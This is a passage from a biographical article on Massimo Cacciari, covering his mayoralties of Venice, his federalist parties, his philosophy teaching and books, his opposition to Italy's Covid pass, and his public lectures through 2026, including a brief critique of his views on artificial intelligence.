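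He won the election of 16 November 1997 much more easily, taking 64.6 per cent in the first round against 20.7 for the centre-right's Mauro Pizzigati and 10.2 for the League's Giovanni Fabris. Six lists supported him, from the refounded communists to a centrist group led by a government minister (l'Unità, *Primo test per i sindaci dell'Ulivo*, 1997). The left also kept Rome and Naples that day, and l'Unità's *Il Pds si conferma primo partito* (1997) reports that the New York Times read the three victories as an endorsement of the direct election of mayors. The political scientist Gianfranco Pasquino, quoted in l'Unità (1997), thought voters had rewarded mayors who governed well. He also noticed that the mayors won more votes than their own coalitions, so part of the success was personal.

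### The islands and the mainland

In 1997, about 300,000 people lived in the municipality of Venice, but only 65,000 of them lived on the historic islands. Most of the rest lived on the mainland, in Mestre and Marghera. Some Venetians wanted to split the municipality in two, but a referendum to do so failed in 1994.

Cacciari wanted the opposite, a "metropolitan city" that would plan for the wider area. In 1994, Venice and Padua commissioned a study of how they could cooperate. According to a chronology by Insula, the company that maintains the old city, he and the mayor of Padua met Giancarlo Galan, the president of the Veneto region, in 1995 to prepare an agreement.

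The new city plan rested on the same idea. Its author, the planner Leonardo Benevolo, told l'Unità in *Venezia, un ponte tra passato e futuro* (1997) that old Venice had lived as an isolated city for a thousand years but could now survive only as part of a modern settlement that included the mainland. His team drew up a separate plan for each part of the municipality instead of spending four years on a single document, so the city could approve urgent works immediately. He pointed to a housing programme worth 360 billion lire (about 186 million euros) and to 300 billion lire of private money for the Molino Stucky, a huge disused flour mill.

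Benevolo was praising his own work seven weeks before an election. His claim that the left had run Venice since 1975 and done nothing for almost two decades was unfair to earlier administrations. It was also inaccurate, since Cacciari's predecessor, Ugo Bergamo, was a Christian Democrat. But Benevolo admitted that the plan's real difficulties had come from inside Cacciari's own majority.

In *Per Venezia ora sogno il metrò subacqueo*, an interview in l'Unità (Sartori, 1999), Cacciari said the city had awarded public works worth 43 billion lire in 1994 and about 300 billion in 1998. He credited the increase to municipal companies that carried out the work while the city paid for it. Workers were dredging canals and restoring buildings. The city spent 60 billion lire a year on social services, more than any other in Italy by his reckoning, and had provided over a thousand homes, enough to rehouse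 poorer tenants after eviction. These figures are Cacciari's own, but the spending on public works left visible results.

He had a harder time at Porto Marghera, where he had studied the labour disputes of the 1960s. Magistrates nearly shut the petrochemical complex in 1998, and the parties and unions disagreed about whether it should stay open. He said the city secured an agreement to invest thousands of billions of lire in cleaning up the plants and the abandoned land around them. As mayor he needed the employers' investments to keep the jobs and clean up the pollution, though as a young workerist he had treated such investments as moves in a struggle with the workers.

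Cacciari admitted that he had failed to stop people leaving the old city, and compared attracting residents to swimming upstream, "worse than salmon". He attributed this not to housing but to families wanting a car outside the door and to living costs 50 per cent higher than on the mainland. Some tenants facing eviction in Mestre even refused the flats the city offered them on the islands. To improve access, he proposed an underwater railway from the airport at Tessera to the Arsenale by way of Murano. His deputy mayor, Michele Vianello, had called a similar scheme absurd in 1992.

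The historian Raffaele Liucci later wrote a pamphlet blaming Cacciari for nearly all the city's present troubles. Saibene (2012), in *Pizza e pasta every time*, reports that no publisher would take it, and disagrees with Liucci's view that Venice still had a future until the late 1980s. Saibene places the turning point at the flood of 1966, when it became clear that the city could not cope alone. Residents certainly began leaving long before Cacciari took office, and a mayor could do little about their wish for a home with a garage. His critics have a better case when they question whether he did enough to limit tourism.

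Cacciari also opposed MOSE, a plan for 78 mobile floodgates to keep high tides out of the lagoon. He had been against it since his time on the city council in the 1980s, according to Lavenda (2015) in *Disenchanted Engagement*, an Oxford thesis on his philosophy and politics. He doubted that the gates would work, and they would stop only the highest tides. Above all, he feared that they would use up the money for routine upkeep. In *Messaggio di apertura*, a message written as mayor, Cacciari explained that high water is always there, even when nobody sees it, because the foundations stand in salt water and the salt rises into the brick and marble and eats them away, which floodgates cannot prevent. By January 1999 the environment ministry's assessment commission had also rejected the project, though this did not end it.

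### La Fenice

Fire destroyed La Fenice, Venice's opera house, on 29 January 1996. As mayor, Cacciari also presided over the body that ran the theatre, and the magistrate Felice Casson charged him with criminal negligence over the fire. A court convicted two electricians of arson in 2001. Cacciari was acquitted of every charge. Casson ran against him in the 2005 mayoral election.

The rebuilding started quickly and then stopped, because firms that had lost the contract appealed to the courts. Cacciari told Sartori that such a trauma could have happened only in Italy. He complained that nobody had halted the work over bribes or fraud, and that for once a major project had begun in record time. In January 1999 he expected the site to reopen soon.

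### Rats in the Grand Canal

In 1999 Cacciari commissioned posters to put people off visiting Venice. Oliviero Toscani, the photographer behind Benetton's most controversial advertisements, created the posters, which showed rubbish, dead pigeons, two hundred rats in the Grand Canal and dogs mating in St Mark's Square. The campaign targeted day-trippers, who stayed for half a day, wore out the city and spent little. Toscani allegedly added a picture of two men kissing, which, as Gail Day points out in *Strategies in the metropolitan Merz*, put homosexuality on a level with vermin.

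Day sees the posters as Cacciari applying his philosophy in local government. Advertising normally makes a place into a product, but the mayor used it to spoil the product, turning the power of the commodity against itself. Day calls this a risky play with "completed nihilism", the idea that one gets beyond the emptiness of capitalist values by pushing it to its end, and connects it with the radical politics of the Venice architecture school.

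Cacciari's own remarks from January 1999 suggest a more ordinary motive for the posters. He told Sartori that Venetians should stop whining about tourism, because it was an industry like any other and turning steaks into lunches was no different from turning sheet metal into Volkswagens. He did concede that the city had to protect its craftsmen and organise tourism better. A mayor who thinks like this has a commercial reason to discourage visitors who cost more than they spend, so the posters can be explained without the theory of nihilism, attractive as that reading is.

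### The "Catalan party" and the defeat of 2000

By 1997 the Northern League had moved from federalism to demanding that the north secede from Italy. Cacciari thought the discontent behind this demand was real and that the centre-left ought to respond to it. According to l'Unità, one of his two aims for a second term was to make Venice the home of a "radical federalism" opposed to both secession and centralised rule from Rome.

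He founded the North-East Movement that year with Mario Carraro, a former president of the Veneto's industrialists, and launched it publicly in January 1998. It aimed to push the centre-left towards a federal reform of the state and to win over voters from the League. The press called it the "Catalan party", after the Catalan nationalists who sought autonomy within Spain. Young people from the region's *centri sociali*, left-wing squats and community centres, also joined, in an unlikely alliance with industrialists.

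The movement never seriously threatened the League. It won 8.8 per cent in the provincial election at Treviso in 1998. By then its two leaders were quarrelling in the local papers, and Carraro left at the end of July. The *centri sociali* withdrew in February 1999. Cacciari was losing interest and working more closely with other centre-left mayors, many of whom joined a new party, the Democrats.

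Cacciari's federalism looks very much like the archipelago put into practice. Centralism corresponds to the hierarchy he feared for Europe, and secession to islands that cut all ties with each other. Lavenda infers a similar connection between the archipelago and Cacciari's decisions as mayor, including the metropolitan city. But when Cacciari defended his record in 1999, he talked about investment, housing and transport, and did not mention the archipelago. He probably saw the parallel, since the match is close and the book and the movement appeared at around the same time. He may not have derived one from the other, though, because the League's success was reason enough for a centre-left mayor in the Veneto to become a federalist.

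Cacciari won a seat in the European Parliament for the Democrats in June 1999, with 74,049 preference votes. He stood in the north-west Italy constituency, which does not include Venice, so he evidently had a following outside his own region. He gave up the mayor's office in January 2000 and ran for president of the Veneto against Galan, whom the League now supported. He lost by a wide margin, took a seat on the regional council and left the European Parliament in May. The defeat largely ended talk of him as a future national leader of the centre-left.

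## San Raffaele, the return as mayor and public debate, 2000–2026

Losing the Veneto election left Cacciari with more time for teaching. According to Fondazione Prada, he directed philosophy at the academy of architecture in Lugano from 1998, when he was still mayor, until 2005. In 2002 he also took on a much larger job in Milan.

### A philosophy faculty next to a hospital

Luigi Verzé, a priest, founded the San Raffaele hospital in Milan and later a university attached to it, which opened with psychology in 1996 and added a medical school in 1998. He wanted philosophers to work alongside doctors and neuroscientists because he thought that people who treat patients should ask what a human being is. Vita-Salute San Raffaele University's *The University* gives 2001 as the start of philosophy. The philosophers spent the first years some twenty kilometres from their colleagues, lecturing in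 the Palazzo Arese Borromeo under an agreement with the town of Cesano Maderno.

According to TopUniversities' *Bachelor's Degree in Philosophy*, the faculty's stated mission was to rethink critically "all forms of human action", beginning with the practices that make up modern civilisation. The courses show more clearly what this meant. In 2006–07, according to Università Vita-Salute San Raffaele's *Guida dello Studente*, the master's degree was in the philosophy "of the mind, the person, the city and history". The 2008–09 guide lists courses on Islamic civilisation and Jewish culture, as well as on the philosophy of mind and on ethics, law and economics. It also lists a course with a title in keeping with Formaggio's ideas, "Aesthetics and forms of making".

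Early teachers included the metaphysician Massimo Donà, the phenomenologist Roberta De Monticelli and Emanuele Severino, who held that nothing truly comes into being or passes away. Severino and De Monticelli had little in common with each other or with Cacciari, so Cacciari was evidently not choosing followers.

Most sources say that Cacciari and Verzé founded the faculty in 2002, a year later than San Raffaele's own date. The university probably counts from the opening of the courses and the others from the first dean. Sources also disagree on when Cacciari was dean. The University of Bologna says he held the post from the faculty's founding until 2005, and Fondazione Bracco also has him starting in 2002, but a literary agency's profile says he was appointed in 2005. San Raffaele's history does not name the deans. The earlier dates are much more likely, since Cacciari became mayor again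 in April 2005 and had good reason to give up a deanship that year. The agency probably mistook the end of his term for its beginning.

Verzé's hospital foundation nearly went bankrupt in 2011, with debts of well over a billion euros, but the university survived. Verzé died on the last day of that year. Cacciari left his chair in 2012 as professor emeritus of philosophy and taught at Bologna on contract in 2013–14.

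### Mayor again, 2005–2010

In 2005 the main parties of the Venetian left chose Felice Casson, the magistrate who had charged Cacciari over the La Fenice fire, as their candidate for mayor. Cacciari ran against him with the support of a small Catholic party and the Daisy, a centrist party that had absorbed the Democrats. Casson won nearly 38 per cent in the first round and Cacciari about 23. The centre-right had divided its vote among several candidates and missed the runoff. Cacciari won the runoff in April with 50.5 per cent, just over 1,300 votes ahead, and must have owed his victory largely to centre-right voters who preferred him to a left-wing magistrate.

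By then he had little chance of stopping MOSE, the floodgates he had opposed since the 1980s. Silvio Berlusconi had laid the first stone in May 2003. When Romano Prodi's centre-left government took over in 2006, the city sent it alternatives. That November, the committee of ministers and local authorities responsible for the lagoon decided, over Cacciari's objections, to finish the gates.

Cacciari turned out to be wrong about whether the gates would work. Engineers raised all 78 against a real high tide for the first time on 3 October 2020 and kept the city dry, and in November 2022 the gates held back one of the highest tides on record. His other objections have held up better. The lowest parts of St Mark's Square flood at tides well below the level at which operators normally raise the gates, so the basilica needed a glass barrier. The project cost more than five billion euros. In June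 2014 police arrested 35 people in an investigation into bribes and illegal party funding around it, including Giorgio Orsoni, Cacciari's successor as mayor. A court later acquitted Orsoni on one count and found the other time-barred. Giancarlo Galan, who had beaten Cacciari in the Veneto in 2000, accepted a plea bargain.

The fourth bridge over the Grand Canal was Cacciari's project. The city had taken up the Spanish architect Santiago Calatrava's design in Cacciari's first period as mayor, and the bridge opened in September 2008, between the railway station and the car terminal at Piazzale Roma. It opened without a grand ceremony because it was years late and far over budget. People slipped on its glass steps, and wheelchair users could not cross. The city later hung a passenger pod from the side for them, but the pod cost well over a million euros, rarely worked properly and was removed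 in 2020. In 2019 Italy's court of auditors ordered Calatrava to pay 78,000 euros for negligence in the design.

Part of the blame belongs to Calatrava and part to the administrations between 2000 and 2005. Still, Cacciari had opposed MOSE by arguing that Venice should spend its money on dull, continual upkeep instead of one spectacular work, and the bridge seems hard to justify by that standard. Another building project of his second term went better. The city gave the disused customs house at Punta della Dogana to the French collector François Pinault, who paid for its restoration and opened it as a museum of contemporary art in 2009.

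### Leaving the Democratic Party

The Daisy merged with the heirs of the PCI in 2007 to form the Democratic Party, and Cacciari joined it. From 2008 he urged the party to organise as a federation with an autonomous northern wing. Galan was asking much the same of Berlusconi's party. Neither leadership agreed, and in 2010 the Northern League became the largest party in the Veneto and won the regional presidency.

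Cacciari did not stand again as mayor that spring. On 23 July 2010, in Mogliano Veneto, he and nine others launched the manifesto of Toward North, a group that wanted federalism, tax reform and freer markets. Most of the ten came from the Democratic Party, but one was Galan's spokesman. Accounts usually date Cacciari's break with the party to 2009, but at least one list of the founders still describes him as a member in July 2010, so the break was probably gradual.

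Toward North lasted longer than the North-East Movement of the 1990s but did not become a mass party either. It opened branches in Piedmont and Lombardy, then helped found Civic Choice, the party of the outgoing prime minister Mario Monti, which took 8.3 per cent in the 2013 general election. Several of its members entered parliament. By then Cacciari had no seat or party, and he has not held office since.

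### The restrainer

*The Withholding Power* came out in Italian that same year, 2013. It is about a few verses in the second letter to the Thessalonians, which is attributed to Paul, though many scholars doubt he wrote it. According to these verses, Christ will not return until lawlessness has shown itself openly, and for now something holds it back. The Greek word for this restrainer is *katechon*. The letter never says what the restrainer is, and refers to it once as a thing and once as a person. Early Christian writers such as Tertullian identified it with the Roman Empire. In the twentieth century the German jurist Carl Schmitt made it the justification for Christian empire in general.

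Cacciari argues that no power can be purely a restrainer. An empire can hold lawlessness back only by taking some of it into itself, and every empire also wants to grow and give its name to an age. The church has a similar difficulty, since it prays for the end of the world while helping to postpone it.

He thinks both kinds of authority have now worn out, leaving a world of permanent crises that no one has the standing to restrain. In his image of this world, Prometheus, whose story he had adapted for Nono, has withdrawn, and his thoughtless brother Epimetheus opens one Pandora's jar after another.

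Giorgio Agamben published a short book on the same verses in 2013, after Pope Benedict XVI resigned. He focused mainly on legitimacy and argued that a church that stops thinking about the last days loses its reason to exist. Cacciari's reading is more useful for politics because it explains why governments that promise only to prevent the worst tend to lose their authority. But almost any state both prevents and creates some disorder, so it is hard to think of a historical case that would count against his reading.

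### Humanists, unobservables and sunflowers

*La mente inquieta* ("The Restless Mind", 2019) is an essay on Italian humanism, the revival of ancient languages and letters in the fourteenth and fifteenth centuries. The historian Paul Oskar Kristeller had argued that the humanists were professional teachers of grammar, rhetoric, history, poetry and ethics, and that most were not philosophers. Cacciari replies that their work on language was itself philosophy. When Lorenzo Valla corrected a text, he was asking how words acquire their meaning and how people live inside a language they have inherited. Cacciari finds the humanists much darker than their reputation suggests. Leon Battista Alberti, who designed harmonious churches, also wrote bitter satires in which neither gods nor men can put the world in order.

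This works well for Valla, Alberti and Machiavelli, but less well for the hundreds of schoolmasters and secretaries Kristeller had in mind. Cacciari and Kristeller are partly talking about different people. Cacciari's humanists also look a lot like the Viennese of *Krisis*.

*Metafisica concreta* ("Concrete Metaphysics", 2023) takes its title from Florensky and returns to the theoretical line of *Dell'Inizio*. It moves from Plato and Aristotle through Descartes, the dispute between Spinoza and Leibniz about substance, Kant and Hegel to present-day physicists. Bresciaoggi (2024) summarises its conclusion as the view that a thing is what it shows to whoever questions it, whether as a scientist, an artist or a theorist, and that part of its nature always remains unobservable. In Aosta on 12 March 2025, Cacciari said that metaphysics tries to show that physical knowledge itself, including knowledge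 of the mind, implies something beyond the physical and biological, which our civilisation has called freedom (Gazzetta Matin's *Cacciari allo Splendor* (2025)).

The second step needs more argument than the first. Physicists accept many things that nobody can observe directly, such as quarks, because their theories need them, and quarks have nothing to do with freedom. Cacciari has to mean something that no theory could ever account for, and a physicist may accept that every observation leaves something out without accepting that such a thing exists.

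*Van Gogh. Per un autoritratto* ("Van Gogh: For a Self-Portrait", 2025) is much shorter, at 160 pages, and easier to follow. Cacciari's main idea is that the things in van Gogh's pictures give of themselves. The suns pour out light, and the other objects twist with the effort to give themselves to one another. In *Cacciari*, a Giornale di Brescia interview of 30 June 2026, he explained that van Gogh wanted to give himself in this way and suffered because he thought he had failed. He compares this with the poverty of St Francis, the subject of his *Doppio ritratto* (2012), and treats van Gogh's cutting of his ear in December 1888 as a sacrifice. In the book he calls the act "euphoric" and "free". But van Gogh had quarrelled with Paul Gauguin that evening and afterwards remembered very little of what he had done, so it is risky to find a considered meaning in the act.

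The comparison with Cézanne is better. Cacciari describes Cézanne as a builder with a strong ego who arranges spaces and harmonises colours, while van Gogh never masters form in that way because he sees the world as unresolved contradictions and dissonances. Cacciari calls confusing van Gogh with the impressionists the worst blasphemy, but this undervalues van Gogh's two years in Paris, when he learned to use their bright colours. Cacciari also says that a withering sunflower cannot end in nothing, since what has been still "is", a view surprisingly close to Severino's.

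### The Covid pass

In July 2021 the Italian government decided to require a certificate, the "green pass", for eating indoors at restaurants and entering museums and gyms. People could get it through vaccination, recovery from Covid or a recent negative test. On 26 July Cacciari and Agamben published a short text against it on the website of the Italian Institute for Philosophical Studies in Naples. They wrote that the pass turned one group of people into second-class citizens and compared it with the internal passports of the Soviet Union. They added that nobody was telling people not to get vaccinated, and Cacciari was vaccinated himself.

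The replies were quick and mostly hostile. Critics pointed out that the unvaccinated could take a test, that Soviet citizens could not get a passport at a pharmacy, and that the Italian constitution lets parliament limit movement and even impose medical treatment to protect public health. Finelli and Toffanin (2021), writing in September, observed that the opponents relied largely on the notions of restricted personal liberty and discrimination, and that Agamben objected more to the substance of the measures than to their formal legality. The Taliban had just retaken Kabul, and Finelli and Toffanin thought this should lead Italians to discuss individual freedom in a less provincial and Eurocentric way.

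Cacciari had a stronger case in the autumn, when the government extended the pass to every workplace and people who refused both vaccine and test lost their pay. He and Agamben then helped set up a commission "on doubt and precaution" with the jurist Ugo Mattei. But the Soviet comparison did him lasting harm. The text had also given readers little reason to expect that the government would withdraw most of the requirements, as it did in the spring of 2022. In 2023 the Constitutional Court upheld compulsory vaccination for health workers, a stricter measure than the pass.

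The centre-left disowned him over the pass and his opposition to Mario Draghi's government, according to Blitz quotidiano, but he kept attacking all the parties during the 2022 election campaign. His name still attracts attention. Over two days one November, thousands of people shared a long text under his name and photograph, and the site Gli Stati Generali headlined its story "The Cacciari who wasn't there", according to the related news listed in Zazoom's *Cacciari* (2026).

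### Technology, Marx and borders, 2025–2026

Cacciari has spoken about artificial intelligence several times, always as part of a wider question about technical power. In Aosta he said that philosophers should ask scientists what Socrates asked, whether they understand what they are doing. In a debate with the philosopher Maurizio Ferraris in Turin on 27 March 2025, he said that politics must govern technology, which could bring liberation or a terrible dystopia (Martinetti, 2025). His fullest statement is *Lezione sull'intelligenza artificiale* (2025), a lecture printed in the journal *Astrid Rassegna*. In it he grants that machines may learn our feelings, our anxieties and perhaps even how to dream, until we can no longer tell whether we are talking to one. But he denies that they can be free. He argues that freedom rests on being conscious of oneself as a single individual whom no definite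 cause explains, whereas a conscious machine would know itself as a product with definite makers. He adds that nobody would spend billions on a machine able to disobey. He worries that this obedient, efficient intelligence will become the model for human work and that people who do not fit it will become superfluous. Yet he calls it ridiculous to demonise technology, and says the same machines could free everyone from imposed labour. His worry about work does not depend on his argument about freedom, which is the weakest part of the lecture. The fact that a machine has known makers does not show that its every act follows from their intentions, and parents can plan a child without making it unfree.

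That worry is an old Marxist one. In an online lecture on 22 February 2021, Cacciari had said that technical progress, once built into production, had become capitalism and exploited labour even more than before. He argued that science cannot promise happiness and that only extraordinary political action could end work as a punishment (VareseNews (2021)).

He gave the centre-left similar advice in August 2026, in an interview with *Il Fatto Quotidiano*. Giuseppe Conte, the leader of the Five Star Movement, had just written that "woke" culture could not be the backbone of a progressive party. Cacciari agreed that the centre-left should talk less about rights in the abstract and more about wages, working conditions and health care. He told its leaders to go back to basics, "for example the analyses of a certain Karl Marx". He said that nobody builds a mass party on the model of the Action Party,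 a small party of anti-fascist intellectuals that broke up soon after the war.

He complained mainly that the centre-left had no programme. He thought a page would do for civil rights, but he wanted to know the parties' views on taxes and how they could ever agree on foreign policy. He found it illogical to write a joint programme before picking a leader, and thought candidates in a primary should compete with rival proposals. Pace (2026) reported in *Cacciari* that he also wanted Conte and Elly Schlein, the Democratic Party's secretary, to step aside. He added that nobody in the country cared about the debate over the primaries, and that the parties' plans for government were what mattered.

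His lectures still fill halls and squares. On the evening of the van Gogh interview he spoke on "Van Gogh's ear" in the main square of Orzinuovi, near Brescia, at a festival on the theme of listening. On 10 October 2026 five hundred people filled the throne room of the ducal palace in Urbino to hear him on borders. He began with Terminus, the Roman god of boundary stones and the only god who refused to make room for Jupiter's temple. Cacciari said that a good border lets people cross it knowingly, while a bad one turns a house into a burrow like the one in Kafka's story, where the animal piles up defences, suspects enemies everywhere and ends up unable to protect itself. His view comes close to that of Rella, who had objected to *L'Arcipelago* that a border joins people as well as dividing them. Zazoom's *Cacciari e i confini da oltrepassare* (2026) excerpts the report of the lecture in *Il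 Resto del Carlino*.

In Turin, Cacciari had said that the founders of the euro hoped it would hasten political union, but that the Union then admitted new members indiscriminately, including some with nationalist governments that did not want political union. He still considered it Europe's only possible future. He also expected that if a great war came, it would be between the United States and China.

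In November 2026 he opened a politics course in Bergamo run by the association Noesis. *L'Eco di Bergamo* took its headline from his definition of the politician as someone who pursues what does not yet exist. He warned that financial and technological power was becoming too concentrated for any single national government to control. In the 1970s he had described politics as the technique of governing other techniques and assumed a state strong enough to govern them.
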